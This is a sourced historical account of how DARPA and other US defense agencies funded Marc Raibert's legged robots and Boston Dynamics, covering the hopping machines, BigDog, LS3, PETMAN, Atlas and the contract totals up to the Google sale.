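# Marc Raibert, Boston Dynamics and military funding: from DARPA's first grant to the pledge against armed robots

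## How DARPA money started Raibert's legged robots, 1980 to 2002

Marc Raibert is an American roboticist who has built machines with legs since about 1980. He founded Boston Dynamics, the Massachusetts company behind the robots BigDog, Atlas and Spot. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980 to 1986 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1986 to 1995, and started the company in 1992 as an MIT spin-off, according to *Marc Raibert*, a short biography from CBMM, an MIT research center. In 2022 he founded the Robotics and AI Institute, a research laboratory that SoftBank has since bought from Hyundai, according to Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026). American defense agencies paid for much of the work he is known for. His view of that money matters because he received it for three decades, first as a professor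 and then as head of a company that later promised not to arm its robots.

The most important of those agencies was DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays outside groups to try to develop risky new technology for the US Defense Department. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers choose problems, look for people who might solve them and fund those people for a few years at a time.

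Much of this money moves through contract research, in which a customer pays for a prototype or a result to an agreed specification. The contractor is paid to do the development and must deliver what the contract lists, whereas a company selling a finished product has to spend its own money first and find buyers afterwards. Boston Dynamics did a small job of this kind for the Office of Naval Research from December 1999 to January 2001 (Playter and Raibert, 2001, *MCM / VSW Mission Profile Simulation Improvements*). The aim was to help commanding officers understand how divers and trained dolphins deal with mines in very shallow water. The company improved its 3D animation, adding divers tethered in pairs and making a dolphin place its marker at the mine more accurately, and delivered the final product as a videotape.

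### The suitcase and the first $250,000

Raibert's first DARPA money came with far less paperwork, at least as he remembers it. He told the story in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Marc Raibert*. In the late 1970s he worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, where he got to know Ivan Sutherland, a computer graphics pioneer who held an endowed chair at nearby Caltech. Sutherland encouraged him to take on a project there. Raibert listed three, deliberately making the first and last sound boring, and put a pogo-stick robot in the middle. Sutherland saw at once that the robot was the one worth doing and gave him about $3,000 from the chair's funds. Raibert built a model by hand in the shop, but it didn't work.

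Raibert and Sutherland took the project to Washington. Sutherland had worked at DARPA, and Raibert says that in those days you could walk in and go down the hallway to see who was there. They found Craig Fields, then a program manager and later the agency's director. Raibert opened a small Samsonite suitcase holding the skeleton of the one-legged machine, and Fields said he wanted to fund it. Raibert was between jobs, but when he joined Carnegie Mellon, Fields sent $250,000, about eighty times what Sutherland had put in.

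This account is one man's recollection, more than forty years later, and the sums and the suitcase rest on his word. The surviving documents are consistent with it. According to a lecture notice, the CMU Robotics Institute's *Machines That Walk*, both men came to Carnegie Mellon in 1980 to build walking machines. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1983) was already their second report to DARPA and covered work from October 1981 onward, so the agency's support must have begun early.

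Raibert began with research on legged movement, not a plan to build a pack mule for soldiers. When Lex Fridman asked on his podcast whether he had seen where the work was going, Raibert answered "No" and said practical machines were not "anywhere in my head." He wanted to understand the fundamentals of how animals move, and as an academic he was mostly trying to make some progress and impress his colleagues. Many of them thought legged robots were a waste of time, so DARPA's early funding seems more important than its size suggests.

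His published case for the research was broader. *Legged Robots* (Raibert 1986) is an article taken mostly from his book *Legged Robots That Balance*. In it, he wrote that existing wheeled and tracked vehicles could reach only about half of the earth's land, that animals on foot could reach much more, and that legged vehicles would find industrial, agricultural and military uses. This is compatible with his account in the 2024 interview, since six years of working machines could have changed what he thought was possible. But the interview alone doesn't show that he named military use in print while DARPA was paying him.

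### Balancing on one leg

The idea behind the pogo stick came from Raibert's dislike of a six-legged robot. He was a graduate student at a conference on how animals move when a speaker showed the robot, which walked very slowly and always kept at least three feet on the ground, so it was stable in the way a table is. Raibert told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his reaction was "wow, that's wrong", because people and animals bounce, store energy in springy tendons and have to predict where their bodies are about to be.

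His 1986 article calls such machines static crawlers. A static crawler always keeps its center of mass above the polygon whose corners are the feet on the ground, and it moves slowly enough that its momentum can be ignored. In 1977, an Ohio State University team built one with six legs and 18 computer-controlled electric motors. It covered several yards a minute.

Dynamic balance means staying upright by continual movement and well-placed steps, as a runner does. The machine may tip briefly, as long as it soon tips the other way to compensate. This helps on rough ground, because the machine can use footholds that are far apart or oddly placed, follow a narrow path, or leave the ground to clear an obstacle.

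Sutherland provided some of the best evidence for this approach by testing the alternative. At Carnegie Mellon he built a 1,600-pound, gasoline-powered walker with six legs and a driver's seat, and his team drove it around a parking lot from October 1982 to August 1983. When it started or stopped, inertia often tipped it far enough to bump its underside on the pavement. Sutherland concluded in *Walking Machine Final Report* (1983) that "six is the wrong number of legs to use" at this size and speed. Six legs work for insects because they are so small that inertia hardly affects them.

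A one-legged machine has to balance and has no other legs to coordinate, so Raibert could use one to study balance by itself. He hired an engineer, Ben Brown, whose first sketch had many joints and springs and looked something like a kangaroo or an ostrich. Raibert pushed for something simpler, and the machine they built had a body, a hip and a springy, telescoping leg. At first it floated on a tilted air table with about six feet of travel. Later it ran around the room on a rig that still confined it to a plane. A cable connected it to its power supply and computer.

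Raibert and his co-workers were surprised at how simple the control could be. They split it into three tasks and let a separate part of the program handle each one.

The first task is to regulate the height of the hop. A pogo stick's energy moves among its spring, its height and its speed on every bounce. When a machine hops in place, all of this energy is in its height at the top of the hop, and equals mgh (mass times gravity times height). So the program estimates how high the machine went and sets how hard the leg pushes on the next landing. The spring returns part of the energy from the previous hop, and the push replaces what the bounce lost.

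The machine's forward speed depends on where its foot lands. While the foot is on the ground, the body swings over it like an upside-down pendulum, slowing down while it is behind the foot and speeding up once it is in front. To hold a steady speed, these effects must cancel over each stride, according to the article, and they do if the motion is symmetric about the foot. In the simplest approximation, a body moving at speed v travels a distance vT during the time T that the foot is down, so the foot should land about vT/2 ahead of the body. At one meter per second and a fifth of a second on the ground, that is ten centimeters. Landing the foot farther forward slows the machine, and landing it farther back speeds it up. In the Fridman interview, Raibert compares this to a pole vaulter, who has to have his body in the right place when the pole sticks.

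The last thing to control is the body's posture. A machine could hop at the right height and speed and still slowly rotate until its hip ran out of travel. To prevent this, a motor at the hip twists the body upright against the leg, but only while the foot is on the ground. Friction then holds the foot in place, which gives the twist something to push against. In the air, the same twist would swing the leg one way and the body the other without changing their combined rotation.

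These tasks affect one another. A push from the leg can tilt the body, and a twist at the hip can change the speed. The program controlled each task as if it were independent and corrected the side effects on the next hop. This worked well enough for the machine to hop in place, recover from a shove, jump small obstacles and run at about 2.6 miles an hour.

Moving from two dimensions to three turned out not to be very hard, though Raibert had expected it to be the scary part. In 1983 a one-legged machine balanced on an open floor without external support, and its top speed was 4.8 miles an hour. A two-legged runner needed little more than the same program applied to each leg in turn. For a trotting four-legged machine, the group borrowed Sutherland's idea of the "virtual leg", in which the program treats two legs that push together as one and so can control a quadruped as if it were a biped.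 These machines still depended on laboratory equipment. Hoses connected the quadruped to a hydraulic pump in the room, and its computer, a VAX, needed an air-conditioned room next door.

### Who else paid for the Leg Laboratory

Raibert's group, the Leg Laboratory, was at Carnegie Mellon from 1981 to 1986 and at MIT from 1987, according to its own reports. A trade-magazine profile in The Engineer from around 2010 instead dates its founding to MIT in 1986. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1989) lists a two-legged machine that did flips in 1986, then climbed stairs and reached 13.1 miles an hour in 1988.

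Both the 1986 article and the 1989 report acknowledge a DARPA contract and a grant from the System Development Foundation, a private funder, but neither gives the amounts. The article lists DARPA's Engineering Applications Office as theקsource of the agency's money, while the report lists its Information Sciences Technology Office. The report also lists the Office of Naval Research as the monitoring agency. By January 1995 the laboratory was writing its progress report for that Navy office. *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals* (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995) describes simulated cockroaches and a two-legged robot that landed seven somersaults out of ten on its best day.

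In return for its money, the military got mostly reports that anyone could read. The report for 1981 and 1982 included a bibliography of about 350 works on legged locomotion. The 1989 report runs to 203 pages and is unclassified, with no limit on distribution. DARPA had paid for a body of public knowledge and trained a group of engineers, but it did not yet have a machine that could leave the laboratory.

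### A simulation company without investors

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 and kept his MIT post for three more years. Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page begins the story on the set of the thriller *Rising Sun*, where he spent what he calls "a week of hell" supplying robots for the background of a scene and realized there was more work to do. But he planned to start a software company rather than a robot company. It would sell software that simulated moving bodies using the laws of physics, which had grown out of the laboratory's research.

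The military was an early customer for simulated people. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had been building a marksmanship trainer for the Navy with a computer figure named Jack, who could run, crawl, shoot and die. Jack did not look very good, because the team was mostly engineering students. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *DI Guy*, the Navy sponsor looked for a commercial contractor to improve Jack's appearance and movement, and gave the job to Boston Dynamics. The company built a better-looking soldier, DI-Guy, and animated it with movements recorded from a real one. Although the firm was founded on physics, DI-Guy's convincing motion came from these recordings, which Raibert had hired another company to make. DI-Guy went on to dominate its niche in military simulation.

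Boston Dynamics next worked on training for the Navy, which had used a video-based system since 1988 to train the crews who launch aircraft from carriers by catapult. Foster reported in *Updating Technology Without Upping the Price* that Boston Dynamics and a partner, American Systems Corporation, had begun replacing it with interactive 3D simulation. The new system ran on PeopleShop, another of the company's programs, which also produced the animated dolphins. Boston Dynamics was therefore earning defense money, some of it for teaching people to shoot, before it had a robot contract from the Pentagon.

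Boston Dynamics tried to find other customers. In the late 1990s it built a simulator on which surgeons could practice stitching blood vessels together, with tools that pushed back against their hands. Surgeons at a trade show were eager to use it and kept returning to beat each other's posted scores. But they thought the company should pay them for their advice, while the company expected them to pay for training. Hospitals might have bought the simulator, but with 12 or 15 employees the company couldn't mount a sales campaign, and Raibert and a colleague ended the project.

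Boston Dynamics had little financial leeway because it depended on its own revenue. Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company was "all bootstrapped" and had no investors until Google bought it, after about twenty years. This probably helps explain why defense work suited it so well, although Raibert does not make the connection himself. A contract pays for development as it happens and comes with a customer. The surgical simulator needed someone to cover its costs until hospitals started buying it, and the company had nobody to do that.

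Sony, rather than the Pentagon, brought Boston Dynamics back to robots by hiring it to make a running version of Aibo, a small, slow-moving robot dog. The engineers replaced Aibo's legs with their own and got it running. They also made a tool that let choreographers design dances for Qrio, Sony's small humanoid. The running Aibo was a little disappointing to watch because something that small only seems to scamper. Still, Raibert says the Sony work "got us back where we belonged." He told The Engineer that the company's first contract to build a robot of its own came in 2003, when DARPA asked for a legged machine inspired by animals and Boston Dynamics proposed BigDog.

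## BigDog and the LS3 pack mule, 2003 to 2015

In 2002, DARPA issued the request for proposals that led to BigDog, for a program named Biodynotics (biologically inspired multifunctional dynamic robotics). Raibert told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he thought 42 proposals came in, of which DARPA funded three. Two of these were BigDog and RiSE, a climbing robot.

Raibert told Machine Design in *Pet projects go robotic* that BigDog was meant to test whether animal-like legs and good balance could bring a robot close to an animal's mobility on rough ground. By 2008 DARPA had a more pressing reason to want that mobility, as program manager Robert Mandelbaum explained in Scientific American's *Leggy "BigDog" Robot Set to Step Up for the Military* (2008): some of America's current wars "happen to have that kind of terrain". A walking robot would also spare the military from building roads. By then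 DARPA had spent $24 million on the technology, nearly a hundred times what Craig Fields had sent Raibert in 1980, and the Army and Marine Corps had also contributed.

### How BigDog worked

Raibert's laboratory quadruped didn't carry its own pump or computer, but BigDog had to carry both, along with an engine to run them. *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quadruped Robot* (2008), by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, describes a two-stroke gasoline engine of about 15 horsepower that drove a hydraulic pump. The pump sent high-pressure oil to cylinders in the legs, each containing a piston. A valve directed the oil to one side of the piston or the other, to bend or straighten the joint. Each leg had four powered joints and a passive, springy one.

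The force on a piston is the oil's pressure multiplied by the piston's area, so at high pressure even a slim cylinder can push very hard. Raibert liked hydraulics because this gives them a lot of strength for little weight, though he admits they also tend to drip.

The team chose a gasoline engine because useful missions would cover many miles. The engine and hydraulic system produced a lot of heat in such a small body, and the engineers went through four engines. They were happy when BigDog first walked for five minutes without overheating. When it reached 19 minutes, Raibert recalled, "we were practically swinging from the chandeliers." By 2010 he put its endurance at more than eight hours.

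About 50 sensors took measurements such as the tilt of the body, the force at each joint and the temperature of the oil. One layer of the control program moved the individual joints. A higher layer coordinated the legs to regulate the body's speed, posture and height, the same quantities that Raibert had controlled in his one-legged hopper. BigDog mostly found its footing by touch. The joint sensors detected when a foot touched the ground, and the program shared the load among the legs and leaned the body forward on climbs and backward on descents.

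The best-known demonstration of this was a March 2008 video, described in TechCrunch's *How to fake a robotics demo for fun and profit* (2024), in which a roboticist kicks BigDog hard and it stumbles and recovers. The kick gave the body sideways speed, which the program estimated from the inertial sensors and the motion of the legs on the ground. The foot-placement rule from the hopping machines also worked sideways. BigDog slowed its body by placing a foot farther out in the direction of the fall, and it could take several steps to get rid of the extra speed. Raibert's team hadn't realized how well this would work until they accidentally drove BigDog over a patch of black ice and watched it catch itself.

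BigDog's published measurements vary because the team kept rebuilding it. In *BigDog*, Playter, Buehler and Raibert (2006) reported a weight of about 200 pounds, a load of just over 110 pounds and a trot of up to 4 miles an hour. In the 2008 paper the robot weighed 240 pounds and normally trotted at 3.5 miles an hour, though it had briefly passed 7 while bounding in the laboratory. It had carried 340 pounds on flat ground, but a load of about 110 was more typical. It had climbed a 35-degree slope of loose, scree-like material, with its front legs reversed for the experiment. Its longest continuous hike was 6.2 miles in two and a half hours.

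These were the best results from separate tests. Raibert told The Engineer that BigDog "didn't do all those things at once", and he expected the next robot to be much harder to build for this reason.

### The Guadalcanal Trail and the human driver

DARPA set the company a milestone on the Guadalcanal Trail at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. In 2008 Scientific American reported that BigDog had to cross a five-mile course with holes and steep inclines, carrying the sort of equipment Marines carry. Raibert credits Martin Buehler, a professor he hired from McGill University, with getting the robot "out of the lab and into the mud". The team spent a lot of time hiking the trail with it.

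BigDog balanced itself and placed its own feet, but a skilled operator walking with it had to do all the looking and steering. Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the robot wouldn't go if the operator did the wrong thing. Years later the company took an electric predecessor of Spot, its commercial robot, to the same trail, and a complete amateur could drive it up and down on the first try.

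The BigDog videos drew criticism for leaving this out. Raibert told the podcast that he now understands the complaint. He said his team wanted to show a machine climbing a hill on legs, while the critics wanted to know whether it could find its own way. "We've always tried to be honest," he said. He edited most of the company's videos himself, because he thought a good one needs no explanation or titles.

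I think his account of the team's intentions is plausible, because the 2008 paper says openly that a human operator usually drives BigDog by radio.

Most people who watched BigDog on YouTube had no reason to read a technical paper about it, and a video without explanation let them assume the robot was more autonomous than it was. Its autonomy mattered to the military too, because a pack mule that needs a full-time driver takes a Marine away from other work.

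The complaint continued after BigDog. In 2018 several technology writers objected that Boston Dynamics released videos and then ignored their questions, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* (2018). Within hours Raibert said at a Wired event that the videos show "not the average behavior or the typical behavior" but a target for the robots to reach.

By 2008 BigDog had followed a person across open ground using a laser scanner, and had walked to a series of GPS positions without human help. According to Scientific American's *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move* (2010), the robot could only follow someone wearing a special vest.

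### Raibert on frightened viewers and military use

Many viewers were afraid of BigDog. Raibert told The Engineer in about 2010 that the videos had drawn some 10,000 responses on YouTube, and that about a third came from people "who think that the robots are coming for them." He accepted that people found the robot creepy, but said his team mostly felt pride at having made something so lifelike. Some of the fear was about weapons. BigDog carried none, but an early reaction to the kick video, Scientific American's *Military robot dog cannot be knocked down*, moved quickly from BigDog to the armed robots already in Iraq.

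The Engineer also asked Raibert whether he had ethical concerns about how the military might deploy his robots. He replied that he was "an engineer who builds robots" and didn't know why anyone would want his views on the question, but said that some people hold a designer responsible for every possible use of a system, while others think the designer only builds a platform and the user is responsible for the rest. He called his own robots vehicles, which could carry sacks of rice or bullets. He had been thinking about the question and was "not sure that I have the answer yet."

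This is closer to the second view, though not quite the same. Both of his examples are cargo, so they don't show what he thought about mounting a gun. He was much more definite about business. When asked about customers outside defense, he said the company was interested but had so much defense work that it was hiring as fast as it could.

### What DARPA ordered

DARPA was planning a larger robot before BigDog's program had finished. In its 2008 call for a Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, it asked for at least two prototypes that could follow soldiers through difficult terrain, "operating quietly as required". The Register's *DARPA seeks bigger BigDog petrol packmule robots* (2008) highlighted a 40-decibel "quiet mode" and a requirement that the robot stay upright when kicked. The Register thought Boston Dynamics was almost certain to win, because the call read like a description of a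 better BigDog. DARPA even included a document titled "Big Dog Information" in its list of *TTO Solicitations*, though this also gave rival bidders information about the robot they had to beat.

Boston Dynamics won the LS3 contract, worth $32 million over 30 months, in February 2010. DARPA's partner was the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tries out new equipment. The robot had to carry 400 pounds for 20 miles and operate for 24 hours without resupply. It could weigh at most 1,250 pounds, including fuel and the 400-pound load, according to DARPA's announcement, reprinted as Solar Daily's *DARPA Begins Legged Squad Support System Program* (2010). That left 850 pounds for the machine and its fuel, about three and a half times the weight of BigDog.

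In a press release quoted in Marcott's *MIT Spinoff Snags Leggy Contract*, Raibert argued that LS3 would reduce injuries and fatigue and make troops more effective in combat by taking 50 pounds off each soldier in a squad. With a 400-pound load, it could do this for eight soldiers. The Washington Times (2015) reported that paratroopers in Iraq had carried up to 101 pounds in 2003, against a recommended maximum of 48 when fighting. Removing 50 pounds would have cut the heaviest of these loads to 51, close to the recommended maximum.

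But a Marine squad has about 13 members, who would need to hand over 650 pounds to get the same relief. That is more than one LS3 was designed to carry. Sharing one robot equally would save each of them about 31 pounds, provided it carried only gear they would otherwise have carried themselves. DARPA wanted LS3 to carry "traditional and new equipment", however, and its 2008 examples included mortars and ladders, which a squad might otherwise have left at base.

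The 2010 specification also included low noise. DARPA listed a "low noise signature" among the program's aims, and Scientific American reported a limit of 70 decibels. Each additional 10 decibels means ten times the sound power and sounds roughly twice as loud. If both figures refer to the same distance, 70 decibels is a thousand times the sound power of the 40-decibel quiet mode in the original call, so a robot could meet the 70-decibel limit and still be easy to hear.

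### The Marines try LS3

The prototype climbed and descended a hill in its first outdoor assessment in January 2012. A two-year series of tests with the Marines and Army began that July. According to DARPA's *LS3*, the agency wanted the robot to travel without a driver in three ways: following closely in its leader's path, staying near the leader while choosing its own route around obstacles, and walking to a GPS position by itself. Carnegie Mellon built the sensor head that made this possible and developed the software with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

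In September 2012 the company showed LS3 to the head of the Marine Corps, General James Amos, and DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar. *Marines, DARPA test robot at Myer* (Dock, 2012) describes the robot climbing muddy hills, getting up after being overturned and running at 7 miles an hour, short of the 10 the contract required. It could not yet distinguish a bush from a solid obstacle, so it wouldn't push through vegetation as a Marine would. Amos, who had seen BigDog several years before, thought the technology was getting "very, very close".

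DARPA's program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Hitt, said in *DARPA Shows Off Big Dog Ground Drone to USMC Commandant* (2012) that the robot had also become roughly ten times quieter, and that squad members could now hold a conversation beside it. EEJournal's *DARPA exhibits Alpha Dog’s latest upgrades* put the engine at 70 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. That level would meet the limit reported in 2010.

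In September 2013 DARPA added almost $10 million to the LS3 contract to pay for an enhanced version of the unarmed robot. Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* lists a quiet power supply for stealth operations, better reliability and better protection against small-arms fire, and gives a deadline of the end of March 2015.

Marines first operated LS3 themselves in November 2013, at Fort Devens in Massachusetts, according to a photo caption from the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab (2013). They practiced using it in basic formations. In the summer of 2014, five Marines took an LS3 across Oahu during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific. The robot followed commands and crossed rugged ground. Smithsonian Magazine's *Boston Dynamics’ Robotic Mule Is Doing War Games With the Marines* (2014) reported that the Marines nicknamed it Cujo and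 that one of its operators said it had become like a dog to him.

LS3 also made a noise like a lawnmower. In December 2015 the Marines confirmed that they had put it into storage. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Warfighting Lab, said that Marines had seen it as "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". *Marine Corps Powers Down Robotic Mule* (2015) also reports that officials had struggled to work out how to maintain the robot in the field and how to fit it into a traditional patrol.

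Raibert defended the robot in an email quoted in *The military is apparently shelving the giant Boston Dynamics robots* (2015). He wrote that LS3 was about 20 times quieter than BigDog and that "shelved" was "not how we think about it." If he meant sound power, 20 times quieter is a drop of 13 decibels, which would make LS3 sound a little less than half as loud as BigDog, which had sounded like a motorcycle. In another part of the email, quoted by Hsu in *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future*, Raibert compared LS3's noise to that of a car or a Humvee. He and the Marines could both be right, since LS3 could be much quieter than BigDog and still too loud for people on foot who were trying not to be heard.

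The Marines' known trials of LS3 took place before the enhanced version was due, so their verdict may not apply to that version's quiet power supply. In September 2015 they tried a quieter robot, an early battery-powered Spot that weighed 160 pounds. It could carry only about 40 pounds and needed someone to drive it, and it also went into storage. LS3's gasoline engine was noisy, but it gave the robot enough power to carry a useful load.

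The robot that the Marines put away was LS3, though some accounts say it was BigDog. Stars and Stripes' *Marines send robodogs to the pound* inserts BigDog's name into Olson's remark and describes a 240-pound robot that carries 400 pounds, which combines BigDog's weight with LS3's load. The $42 million cost it gives is LS3's, the sum of the original $32 million and the $10 million added in 2013. BigDog was still a research machine when its own program ended, after showing that a legged robot could carry a load over rough trails. Marines tested LS3 as possible equipment. When they put it away, the DARPA contract had ended and they had no further experiments planned.

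## Atlas, the DARPA Robotics Challenge and the sale to Google, 2009 to 2017

Boston Dynamics began building a two-legged robot for the Defense Department while its engineers were still driving BigDog up trails. PETMAN, short for Protection Ensemble Test Mannequin, was a moving dummy for testing the suits that protect soldiers from chemical weapons. Testers can't expose people to these chemicals, and their existing mannequins could make only a few movements. This was a serious limit because a suit that keeps gas out while its wearer stands still may leak when the wearer squats or crawls.

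The Pentagon wanted a mannequin that could move and sweat like a soldier, and it asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether anyone could build one. The council's report, *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008), concluded that engineers could meet most of the requirements separately but not yet all of them together. It recommended that the Pentagon decide which requirements mattered most, hire qualified contractors for particular parts, and use other kinds of tests alongside the mannequin.

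Several contractors shared the work on PETMAN. According to Army Technology, the Midwest Research Institute led it under a $26.3 million contract, one company made the system that controlled the mannequin's temperature, and others designed and built the sealed test chamber. Boston Dynamics made the robot, reusing BigDog's basic mechanical design and walking program. Army Technology reports that DARPA awarded the main contract, but DARPA later called PETMAN an Army program.

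The early prototype looked like "a box on legs", as Edwards put it in *PETMAN robot to closely simulate soldiers* (2010). It already walked from heel to toe, wore shoes, and stepped sideways to recover when someone pushed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A new step forward for robots* (2009). It reached 4.4 miles an hour. The later version had arms and a flexible back for calisthenics, and walked at up to 3 miles an hour, according to Fire Engineering's *Firefighting Technology*, which summarizes Nelson, Saunders and colleagues' *PETMAN* (2012). Boston Dynamics delivered the robot to the test facility, and Nanowerk's *DARPA reveals their most human-like robot yet* reported that it was going through validation experiments there. Most details of the program were kept confidential, so it is hard to tell how much the military learned about its suits.

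"At first, I wasn't an enthusiast for the humanoids," Raibert told the Lex Fridman Podcast. He cared about what a robot could do and was put off by humanoid features that were only cosmetic. PETMAN was an exception because it needed a human shape to fit a soldier's suit. Raibert changed his mind once his company was working on humanoids and he saw how strongly people, including other engineers, responded to them.

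### How PETMAN became Atlas

Under a separate research program called M3, DARPA paid Boston Dynamics to make the PETMAN design more mobile. The resulting robot was named Atlas. In April 2012 the agency announced that it intended to buy about eight identical humanoids from Boston Dynamics for a new contest, without competitive bidding. DARPA's *Sole Source Intent Notice for Humanoid Robot Systems* (2012) explains that few humanoids existed and that DARPA judged the company the "sole viable supplier" that could deliver in time. Other companies had 45 days to object by showing that they could do the job.

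Earlier defense money had given Boston Dynamics, a small company, a large advantage. The Army had paid for the humanoid, DARPA had paid to improve it, and by 2012 no rival had anything comparable to offer.

DARPA (2012) awarded the $10,882,438 contract on August 10. If the company built eight robots, that comes to about $1.36 million each, but the price also covered development, repairs and support in the field. AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA* describes it as a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government reimburses the company's allowable costs and pays an agreed fee on top. This suited a company with no investors because the government carries most of the risk of cost overruns.

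Atlas stood 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 330 pounds, according to Pellerin's *DARPA-Funded Robot Designed for Disaster Relief Tasks* (2013). It had 28 hydraulic joints, as Make: reported in *DARPA’s New Humanoid Robot, ATLAS* (2013).

### A contest for disaster robots

The DARPA Robotics Challenge grew out of the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where radiation kept people away from equipment they needed to reach. DARPA wanted robots that could work in such places under human supervision. In the scenario that the robotics website Hizook described in April 2012, the robot would drive a vehicle to a building, unlock a door, cross a hallway strewn with rubble and climb a ladder. It would then find a leaking pipe, close the nearby valve and replace a faulty pump.

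Some teams built their own robots. Others wrote software and competed in a simulation, and DARPA lent the best of them an Atlas. According to DARPA (2013), seven teams came to Boston Dynamics' headquarters in July 2013 to see their robots. DARPA called Atlas "a physical shell" for the software the teams would write. They had less than six months to get the software ready for the trials that December.

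The New York Times reporter John Markoff called the trials "glacially slow" in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015). Ropes kept the robots from falling, and people had to place them in the vehicle for the driving task. Some reporters compared the event to watching paint dry. The Japanese team Schaft won with 27 of a possible 32 points, using its own robot. The best Atlas team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, came second with 20.

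Atlas was still slow more than a year later. University of Michigan Engineering (2015) described one climbing cinder-block stairs. It shifted its weight to one side, lifted a foot onto the first step, hoisted the rest of its body and stopped. Jessy Grizzle, a professor there, joked that it was going to "contemplate life for a while" before its next move. The robot seems to have moved more like the cautious walkers Raibert had rejected as a student than like his hopping machines. The hardware came from a company devoted to dynamic balance, but each team had to write its own software, and a fall could break the robot.

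Some teams were trying to plan faster movements. In a 2015 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker explained that MIT's software treated a movement as an optimization problem, searching for the best motion that satisfied constraints such as where the feet had to go. To plan a jump or a run, the team added the robot's physics as another constraint, which ruled out any motion that the forces on the body could not produce. Honda's humanoid ASIMO could plan very quickly because its software assumed that the body's center of mass stayed at a constant height, which simplifies the mathematics but rules out jumping.

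The finals took place in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015, with a $2 million prize. The robots had an hour to complete eight tasks that would take a person less than ten minutes, and this time they had no safety ropes. DARPA also slowed the wireless link at times to imitate the poor communications of a real disaster. Operators who could see only part of what was happening could not steer every joint, so the slower link favored robots that could turn a door handle or cross rough ground on their own. But Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Markoff, "Without the person, these machines could hardly do anything at all."

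KAIST, a Korean team, won the prize, according to press coverage collected in MIT CSAIL's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, June 2015*. It completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with its own robot. IHMC's Atlas also completed all eight, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and came second again. Many robots fell during the finals, including the Atlases of IHMC and MIT on the first day.

Boston Dynamics did not enter a team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Raibert mentioned this on the Lex Fridman Podcast while explaining that his company rarely thought about competition: "we didn't compete. We provided the robots." It had done the same in an earlier DARPA program, building a small quadruped called LittleDog while other institutions wrote the software. Raibert didn't say why the company stayed out of the Challenge, but one likely reason is that its contract required it to maintain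 the Atlas teams' robots, which would have been awkward if it was also trying to beat them. DARPA also wanted to compare software, and identical robots made that easier.

### Google buys the company

On December 13, 2013, a week before the trials, Google confirmed that it had bought Boston Dynamics. It was Google's eighth robotics purchase in about six months, and the others included Schaft. Andy Rubin, who had led the development of the Android phone software, ran the robotics effort. Google did not disclose the price. Just before the sale, Boston Dynamics transferred DI-Guy, its simulated soldier, to another simulation company.

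Google executives said the company would honor Boston Dynamics' existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself, according to Markoff's *Google Adds to Its Menagerie of Robots* (2013), also in The New York Times. Under Google's ownership, Boston Dynamics spent about fifteen months developing a quieter LS3, a pack robot for the Marines. That work was due to continue until March 2015, and the Atlas teams needed support until the finals that June.

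Raibert welcomed the sale. He told Markoff that he was excited by Google's ability to think "very, very big" and by its resources.

### Was Boston Dynamics a military contractor?

The same article by Markoff says that Raibert had said "in the past" that he did not consider his company a military contractor and that it was merely trying to advance robotics technology. Markoff gives no date or direct quotation, so it is not clear how Raibert defined "military contractor". BuzzFeed News' *Google Joins The Military-Industrial Complex*, however, called Boston Dynamics "a military robotics contractor".

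The company's income from the Defense Department is easier to establish. *Boston Dynamics, Inc*, a private compilation of federal contract data by Government Contracts Won, lists the company's defense awards for each year from 2000 to 2020. The awards from 2000 to 2013, the year of the Google sale, total $154.2 million.

| Years | Net defense awards | Work for the military in this period |
|---|---|---|
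| 2000–2002 | $3.7 million | Simulation and training software |
| 2003–2009 | $39.7 million | BigDog and other early robots |
| 2010–2013 | $110.8 million | LS3 and Atlas |
| 2014–2020 | −$4.7 million | The last DARPA contracts, then few new awards |

About 72 percent of the money up to 2013 came in the four years before the sale. The later total is negative because the government took back more than it newly awarded, which usually happens when a contract ends with money unspent.

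Contracts reported elsewhere account for a good part of the total. The Army awarded $2.8 million for a robotic mule, with Raibert as principal investigator, according to Inknowvation's *The Robotic Mule*. In July 2007 Defense Industry Daily reported a $10 million contract for a fast, dog-like robot. With $42 million for LS3 and $10.9 million for Atlas, these contracts add up to about $66 million.

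The real total is probably higher than $154.2 million. The list starts in 2000, so it omits the company's first eight years and DARPA's grants to Raibert's university laboratory. It may also miss work that Boston Dynamics did as a subcontractor. PETMAN's $26.3 million went to the Midwest Research Institute, and the share it passed on to Boston Dynamics might not appear under the company's name. The list also omits purchases after 2020, such as a Spot package worth up to $472,755 that the Naval Research Laboratory ordered in 2023, according to HigherGov's *N0017323P2054*.

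These figures don't show what share of the company's revenue came from defense, because Boston Dynamics was private and had some other customers, such as Sony. But Markoff wrote that by 2013 it had not sold robots commercially and had worked mostly for Pentagon clients. A salesman Raibert was interviewing remarked that everybody knew Boston Dynamics but that it had no products at all, "which was true", he told the Lex Fridman Podcast.

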